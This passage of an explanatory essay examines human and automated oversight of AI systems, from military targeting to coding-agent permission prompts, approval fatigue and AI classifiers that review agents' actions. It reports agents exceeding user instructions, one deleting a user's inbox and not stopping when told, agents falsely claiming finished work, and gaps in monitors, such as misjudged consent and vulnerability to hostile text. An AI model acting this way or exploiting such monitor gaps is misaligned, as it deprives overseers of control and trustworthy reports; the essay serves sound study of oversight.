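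But an AI model can make the same mistake as the people it is checking. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that in a test by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran as a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials. This result casts doubt on Albergotti's suggestion that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. The test does not measure how well Maven's new checks work, because that depends on which model they use and what information it receives.

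Zhang (2026) argues in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that software is replacing the people whose job was to protect civilians. If a person must investigate each flagged target, a one-person team at Central Command could not investigate many. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

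There is little evidence so far that Maven protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined its early use in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. A change in the fighting could also have caused the rise, and Maven was much simpler then than it is now.

The new warnings may also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources described. Before the strike, some users wrongly believed that Maven would flag a stale record. It now sometimes does, so they have a better reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

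Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. If it flags a school that the database lists as a base, planners can drop the target, but the entry stays wrong until a person changes it. Nobody corrected the Minab entry for years.

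## People approving the actions of AI agents

Most people who supervise AI agents have more time than the operators of air-defence systems. When a coding agent asks for permission to run a command, it waits, and the programmer can open a file, search the internet or ask a colleague before answering. Human approval should therefore often be a real check on what an agent does. Studies from 2026 suggest that people seldom use this time well, though some of the most quoted figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

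### A session with a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. The agent reads the relevant files without asking. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network. A prompt shows the proposed action, such as the text of a command, and the programmer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about actions of that kind. Even a small repair could need a dozen answers, as the agent edits a file, runs the tests, installs a missing package and runs the tests again.

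Users cannot always tell from a command's text what it will do. If the agent asks to run a script, the prompt may show only the script's name, which looks routine whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that contained too little information to judge. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

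Claude Code's settings determine how often the programmer sees a prompt at all.

| Setting | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read and analyse files, but not edit them |
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands |
| Auto | Most things, but a second AI model reviews the riskier actions and can block them |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
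| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, without review |

The programmer is in the loop in Manual mode, but at most on the loop in the auto and bypass modes. In those modes they can interrupt the agent, but the program does not pause to give them time to do so.

These settings also make mode confusion possible. The user switches between them with a keyboard shortcut, which requires no confirmation for auto mode, and a status bar shows which one is active. Anthropic warns that helper agents inherit the main agent's auto or bypass setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. A programmer used to Manual mode might wait for a prompt that never comes, though a notice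 in the program makes this less likely.

### From single commands to finished work

With fewer prompts, an agent can work for longer and return with changes to many files. An Anthropic study, summarised in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that over three months the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Stretches this long were rare, and a typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds.

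Programmers review a coding agent's changes in a "diff", which shows the old and new code side by side. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. More than half found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat, according to the blog post *RADAR at Meta* (2026).

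Developers therefore rely more on indirect evidence. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists passing tests, screenshots and similar material that the agent can supply. Such evidence is useful, but if the agent has misunderstood the task, the tests it writes may contain the same misunderstanding. The reviewer would then be like the people who checked the Minab target against the database that contained the error.

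People who review the finished code can also miss harm that the agent did along the way. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers they surveyed kept or audited a log of their agents' actions.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, without explaining the rise. The company thought such a high rate suggested that many people were clicking reflexively, but acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

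We can't tell from an approval rate alone whether reviewers are careful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model at OpenAI that reviews Codex's requests in place of the user. It approves about 99% of them, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it stopped about nine in ten of the harmful actions in one set of tests. To judge a reviewer, we need to know how many of the requests were bad and how many of those the reviewer caught.

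An approval rate also doesn't count the prompts that people have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the bypass setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. If users mostly silence routine requests, the ones they still see should be riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate somewhat more worrying.

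Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual requests. Rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a different one, so users did not necessarily find errors in 39% of plans. But people may also find a plan easier to judge than a command, because it describes the work in ordinary language and comes when changes are still easy to make.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that trust, time pressure and the importance of the task all affected how closely people checked an agent's actions. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

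### How many planted errors people catch

Researchers can plant errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

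| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 1,053 testers | One dangerous command among routine ones | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' 36 programmers | Hidden defects in code that had passed basic checks | 39% |
| Yan's 34 participants who approved every action | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 59.6% |

Yan's participants probably did best because their task was easiest. Bad requests came up often, were in plain language, and concerned things that everyone understands. The participants also approved 94% of the actions the task required, so they did not do well just by refusing a lot. Some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may have been sincere. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even though nobody had asked for it. Excluding that action, participants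 blocked about 68% of the bad requests, but more than a third of them still let the assistant read private messages.

Anthropic's result is much worse, and Anthropic stood to benefit from it because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands. If they refused 3%, like ordinary users, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a safe one. In that case they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but they still approved more than six in seven of the dangerous ones.

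The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were told that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but many accepted code that passed them as good enough. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. On 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove they looked harder from the start.

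When a failed check and a comment exposed the defect, participants readily noticed it. This seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others.

Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people resolved.

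Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be as careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is too small for the survey to establish as real. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since the seven types of action ranged from internet access to reading secret files.

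### How supervising agents may weaken supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start with the demands on the user's attention. The user has to do their own work and guard against the agent's mistakes at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. So people take shortcuts, such as assuming that a plan accurately describes what the agent will do. After enough requests for permission, they develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

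Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate when people don't use them. The second part of the argument extends this point to people who hand their work to agents, including newcomers who may never learn to judge that work.

The third part is a possible feedback loop. Companies can use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified summaries without anyone intending it, and those summaries would make the next round of approvals even less careful.

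The strongest evidence is for loss of attention. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could come from differences between testers, if those who got through the most prompts also clicked fastest.

The evidence on skill is more indirect, and much of it comes from other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents did no worse at catching defects, but a single study of 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Their finding about programming ability suggests that any loss of skill would matter. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk and do not report a case of it.

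They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it better.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, makes a narrower argument that does not depend on long-term loss of skill. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his view that human approval is not necessarily the "gold standard". He compares reviewers with hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes his prediction that people who repeatedly approve agents'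 actions will do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

Anthropic's figures fit the decline that Brandwine describes, but not the good start. The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation. They may not have understood the commands, may have expected them to be safe, or may not have cared about a test environment. More frequent breaks would do little to fix any of these problems.

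Brandwine instead proposes "accountability end to end", in which the person who sets an agent to work remains responsible for what it does, and the agent has narrow permissions and its own identity in the logs. This gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but holding someone responsible for an outage does not prevent it. Amazon also sells services for running agents, and as Hembree notes, those services are worth less if every action has to wait for a person's approval.

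Amazon still uses and recommends human review. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, its cloud division, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It tells customers to require stricter approval for actions such as payments and deletions, and to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after disruptions in which it lost orders, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. These measures are consistent with Brandwine's complaint, which was about people repeatedly approving actions, not about human judgement in general.

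### Supervising by exception

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to let the agent work and step in only when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it at least 750 times. But interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

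The rise in interruptions shows that people who stop approving each action do not necessarily stop watching. It does not show that they catch more errors, because a user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop it, while a user in Manual mode can refuse a request. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caveat that some of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

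Interruption also works better for some errors than others. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). A person can notice an agent heading in the wrong direction over several minutes and redirect it, but a destructive command may finish in a second. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

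People do catch serious errors. Anthropic has collected 52 cases from its employees' real sessions in which Claude attempted a dangerous action that the employee had not authorised. Some are in the collection because the employee reviewed the action and refused it. The collection can't be used to calculate how often people catch such actions, because it excludes those that nobody noticed.

Supervision can also start before the agent does anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who anticipate particular mistakes and configure the agent to avoid them, or who revise its plan before it begins. Wu and colleagues report that developers who compare the old and new code say they less often approve some of the riskiest actions without close review. The comparison could give them something concrete to check, or careful people could be more likely both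 to compare code and to review risky actions closely.

A company can instead review an agent's unusual actions after they happen. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI system that examines the logs when security software reports unusual behaviour by an agent, and passes its analysis to a human team. This spares people from reading every log, but it happens too late to prevent irreversible damage.

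### How agents differ from older systems

Like the older systems, agents work fast and present people with many decisions, few of which are bad, so the experiments on attention probably apply to agents too. A permission prompt has no countdown like the Patriot's, so users, like the analysts who used Lavender, hurry mainly because they have many decisions to make and want to finish.

But an agent's actions are much more open-ended. A Patriot operator had to decide whether to launch, and testers had already found the main way the computer could mislead operators. A coding agent can combine commands in ways that neither its developers nor its user has seen before. Teaching people to recognise known failures should still help, but it will cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

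An agent can also present an argument for its own action, whereas the Aegis display gave the Vincennes crew an altitude that they had to interpret themselves. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners rely partly on an agent's visible reasoning to understand what it is doing. This reasoning can help a reviewer spot a misunderstanding, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that it may not reflect what led to the action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. A reviewer who has read the explanation therefore still needs to check the work.

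Finally, people often give agents work that they could not do themselves. More than half of those developers used agents to explore unfamiliar code or technology. The radar operators knew what it would mean to shoot down an aircraft, but someone who has never used a programming language may be able to see only that a web page loads, and not that the code behind it is insecure.

People can often undo mistakes in software, which is a large advantage over missiles. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so a bad edit usually wastes only some time. A reviewer can therefore reasonably approve many edits with little thought and save attention for irreversible actions, provided that the reviewer can tell which those are.

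### Automated checks on agents' actions

Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI models to make most of these decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

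Codex lets the agent work freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and an automated reviewer checks only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

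| Check | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 9.7% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the most informative figure because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. For example, it might treat a vague request to tidy something up as permission for a drastic deletion.

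False alarms were rarer. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, though the users may have been wrong to approve some of them.

Anthropic's figures also show that reducing false alarms made its classifier miss more dangerous actions. The classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick filter, wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second rechecks only what the first has stopped, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch dangerous actions the first missed. Adding the second stage spared users about 81 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

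The two companies disagree about what the reviewing model should see. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the material the agent has read, so that text from the agent or a hostile web page can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. In its tests, including this text also made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's updates and the relevant results of earlier actions. This provides more context, but also more text from the agent under review. AWS prefers fixed rules for deciding which actions need human review, because hostile text could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless.

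In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 143. Together, they would have blocked 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful.

Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. *RADAR at Meta* reports a similar comparison for finished code. Meta's automated review put more than 331,000 changes into use, and they caused problems at one-fiftieth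 of the rate of changes reviewed by people. The system is designed to pass low-risk changes, which may explain most of the difference.

Neither company treats its check as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues write that theirs does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The check also does not examine what the agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

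People who receive fewer requests do not necessarily judge them well. In a second group in Yan's study, an AI model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 participants in this group still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

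## What helps reviewers catch machine errors, and what the rules require

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre near Moscow, correctly told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches, and the program that should have filtered out such signals had failed.

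### What Petrov knew

Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of its warning as "highest". He had three main reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the system had reported only five. The system was new, and he did not entirely trust it. The operators of the ground radars also told him that they had registered no missiles.

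The radar evidence was weaker at first than it sounds, because ground radars cannot see beyond the horizon and would not have detected a real missile for some minutes. The size of the attack was a better clue, because Petrov knew before the siren went off how large an attack to expect, and that knowledge did not depend on the satellites. Even so, he told the BBC that he had never been sure, and put the odds at 50-50. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that he described his decision as partly an educated guess.

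Petrov phoned headquarters to report a malfunction, according to the BBC article, which also says he decided not to report the launches. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that the alert went up the chain of command automatically, contrary to the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors. Podvig said "nobody would've pressed the button", because several higher command centres would have assessed the alert and Soviet leaders would have launched only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on their territory.

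Russia's mission to the United Nations also denied that one officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but Podvig's account of the procedure supports the claim. A confirmed alarm could still have been dangerous. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought Soviet leaders who feared an American attack might have decided to strike first.

Petrov was right to refuse under pressure, though he probably did not save the world single-handedly. He believed at the time that nobody would be able to correct any mistake he made. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over errors in his logbook.

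### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Even with a very accurate warning system, most alarms will be false if the event it looks for is rare enough, as may have happened with Patriot's missile warnings in Iraq. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without an attack. Only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would then be real.

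Over ten million nights, we would expect 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms are real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The alarm raises the probability of an attack almost 1,000-fold, but it is still probably false. Petrov's first reason for doubt would lower the probability further. If 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 5,000.

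These figures do not show that Petrov was wrong to think the odds were even. With the same prior chance of attack, the odds after an alarm would be roughly even if the system gave a false alarm on only one night in 100,000. He might also have thought an attack more likely than usual, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Nobody had a reliable estimate of either the false alarm rate or the chance of attack.

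A 1% chance of nuclear attack is enough to justify checking every other source and alerting other people, but not launching missiles.

### Deciding before the machine answers

Petrov compared the warning with what he already expected a real attack to look like. Some experimenters have tried to give reviewers a similar advantage by asking for their own answer before showing them the machine's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI's suggestions for reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses software by customer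 satisfaction may well reject those designs.

Experts may also become too attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first did not make them slower.

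Asking people to decide first therefore makes them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It makes most sense when the reviewer is good at the task and the machine's errors are serious. It helps little if a programmer cannot write the code an AI agent has produced, and it would remove most of the time the agent saves. Such a programmer could still list beforehand the files the agent should need to change, which takes a minute and gives them something to compare the result with.

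### Explanations, sources and uncertainty

A machine's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to a reviewer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues tested this with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained contradictions.

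The result for sources fits the accidents, in which people often needed evidence from outside the machine. But a source helps only if the reviewer opens it and it does not repeat the machine's mistake. A link to the old military database, for example, would not have helped anyone reviewing the Minab school.

Explanations have also failed to help trained professionals catch errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. A model deliberately biased, for instance to wrongly associate old age with pneumonia, lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, which could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference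 between the two declines was too small to rule out chance.

Showing uncertainty has had more promising results. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some wrong advice.

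A model's expressed uncertainty has to match how often it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth. Such wording adds almost no work for the reviewer, but it cannot expose an error made with high confidence, such as the false alarm that the Soviet computer labeled as having "highest" reliability.

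### Reminders and the effort of objecting

Designers may keep adding warnings to pay attention because they are easy to add. Skitka found that putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Tesla tried stronger measures after American regulators linked foreseeable misuse of its Autopilot driving system to at least 13 fatal crashes. Kahn and colleagues report that its 2023 software update made alerts more prominent and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Regulators opened a new investigation into the update four months later, and its effect was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote.

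Making it easier to object may help more. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to correct every error they flagged, which they could avoid by approving the suggestion. This requirement made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

An organisation could let reviewers flag a doubtful case with one click and send it to someone else for correction. The second person's time costs money, and some flags will be mistaken. But reviewers who must write a report after every refusal, and nothing after an approval, have a clear incentive to approve.

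### Planted errors and practice

Reviewers see few errors from a good machine, and rare things are easy to miss even when people are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures for a tool among other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and most failed. Short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and people stayed ready to report a target when targets became rare again. The practice made people report targets on less evidence rather than improving their eyesight, so it can also increase false alarms.

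Airports already do something similar, using software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This gives screeners practice and measures their performance. But ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Good scores on planted images would therefore not be enough to show that a checkpoint works. The failures do not show that planted images are useless, since some of the attempts tested body scanners and searches rather than X-ray screening.

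Seeing a machine fail in training can make people check it more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked more of the evidence behind its later diagnoses than those who had only been told that it could fail, but they still did not check everything they needed to. Adding a few failures to training seems a small burden for a job such as operating a Patriot battery, although a group of 24 is too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

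General lessons about AI seem to offer less protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of the doctors received correct advice from a chatbot, and the other half received advice with errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from the chatbot's errors.

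### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, but each may work less carefully because the other is there. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, had 42 people inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them believed a robot had already inspected the boards. When the robot missed five defects, these people found 3.3 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups spent about as long on each board and looked at about as much of it, so those who believed a robot had gone first seem to have paid less attention to what they saw.

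The best evidence on how to use a second reviewer comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which an AI first rated each mammogram's risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

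Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI arrangement found 338 cancers, against 262 with ordinary double reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The rate of false alarms was almost the same. To find out what each arrangement had missed, Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings and found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI arrangement found more cancers at screening while missing more of the dangerous ones.

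The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot show how much the AI's ratings, its marks and the second reader each contributed. It also does not show that radiologists were good at catching the AI's errors. For patients, this matters less than whether the screening as a whole finds more cancers. The second reader looked at the image as well as the first reader's verdict.

### The European rule

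The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many systems for hiring, lending, policing and border control. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The company must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system.

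Organisations that use high-risk AI systems share the duty with developers. Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because reviewers may otherwise rely on each other. But the law exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

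None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

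The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how to prove that their oversight is effective.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that requiring awareness does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The experiments support this, since even Skitka's best training did not reduce omission errors. An employer could train reviewers about automation bias and still give them 20 seconds per case. The broader duty to make oversight effective should rule this out, but regulators will need a way to measure effectiveness to enforce that duty.

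European Commission researchers have tested oversight in hiring and lending, two of the areas the Act covers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with AI recommendations, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Each person saw only a few recommendations, and discrimination is hard to detect in a single case because a rejected woman may have been the weaker candidate. An auditor comparing thousands of decisions would have a much better chance of detecting it, so human review of individual cases is probably the wrong way to catch discrimination.

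### The Pentagon's rule

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. It allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and it does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon.

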